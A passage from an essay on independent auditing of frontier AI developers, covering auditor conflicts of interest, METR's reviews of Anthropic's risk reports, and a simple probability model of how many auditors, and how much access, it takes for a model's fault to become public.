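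Relying on such a check would not mean trusting the developer. If a chip makes it impossible for a company to misreport a result, an accurate report is no evidence that the company is honest. Anthropic's correction about training pressure is better evidence of honesty, because METR could not have forced the company to make it.

The objection that auditors aren't independent is harder to answer. Developers mostly choose who assesses them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor that wants future work may avoid displeasing a client even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. They compare this to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Accountants often consider a firm's independence at risk if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Specialist AI auditors could find it hard to stay below that limit because there are so few leading AI companies.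 Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could fund audits instead. Insurers have a particularly good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. There is little evidence yet on how well these alternatives work.

The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as customers of a growing auditing industry. Some of those calling for more oversight have interests of their own. Desai, who asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who will audit the auditors under a White House agreement on AI, runs a firm that sells such assessments. According to The Decoder, Brundage's institute, AVERI, raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, to promote independent audits. None of this makes their arguments wrong, but it is a reason to check auditors' work too.

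Outside reviewers would still depend on developers for access if someone else paid them. Donors support METR, but it can't review a company's unreleased material unless the company provides it. In both 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports, the company could veto publication. METR hopes to limit such rights in future to removing sensitive information. The veto was less harmful because Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

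METR's reviews are some evidence of its independence. An auditor that cared only about keeping its access would have been less likely to write that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, or to publish how the company had miscounted its survey. But in all three reviews METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. A timid auditor might criticize the details and approve the conclusion, but so might an honest one if the risk really was low. So the reviews are better evidence of METR's independence on the details than on the conclusion that matters most to Anthropic.

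Having several auditors would reduce the dependence on any one of them. As the earlier calculations showed, sources that fail independently can support a claim much better than a single source can. How much several auditors add depends on who chooses what they see. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and that

- the developer would publish it unprompted 30% of the time;
- when the developer keeps quiet, the material it selects for auditors contains signs of the fault half of the time;
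- an auditor who has material containing such signs finds and reports the fault 80% of the time, independently of other auditors.

| Arrangement | Chance that the fault becomes public |
|---|---|
| No auditor | 30% |
| One auditor, with material the developer selected | 58% |
| Three auditors, with the same selected material | 65% |
| One auditor with full access | 86% |
| Three auditors with full access | 99% |

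Even a single auditor nearly doubles the chance that the public hears about the fault, although the auditor is far from fully trustworthy here and sees only material the developer selects. Adding two more auditors with the same material hardly helps, but giving one of them full access helps a great deal. If the developer knows this, whether it invites more auditors or opens more of its records is some evidence of how much it wants auditors to find.

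The figure for three auditors with full access also assumes that they don't all rely on the same faulty tool. There may be too few qualified people to make such audits routine. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety assessments of the most advanced AI, and many of the experts who could join them own shares in the companies they would assess.
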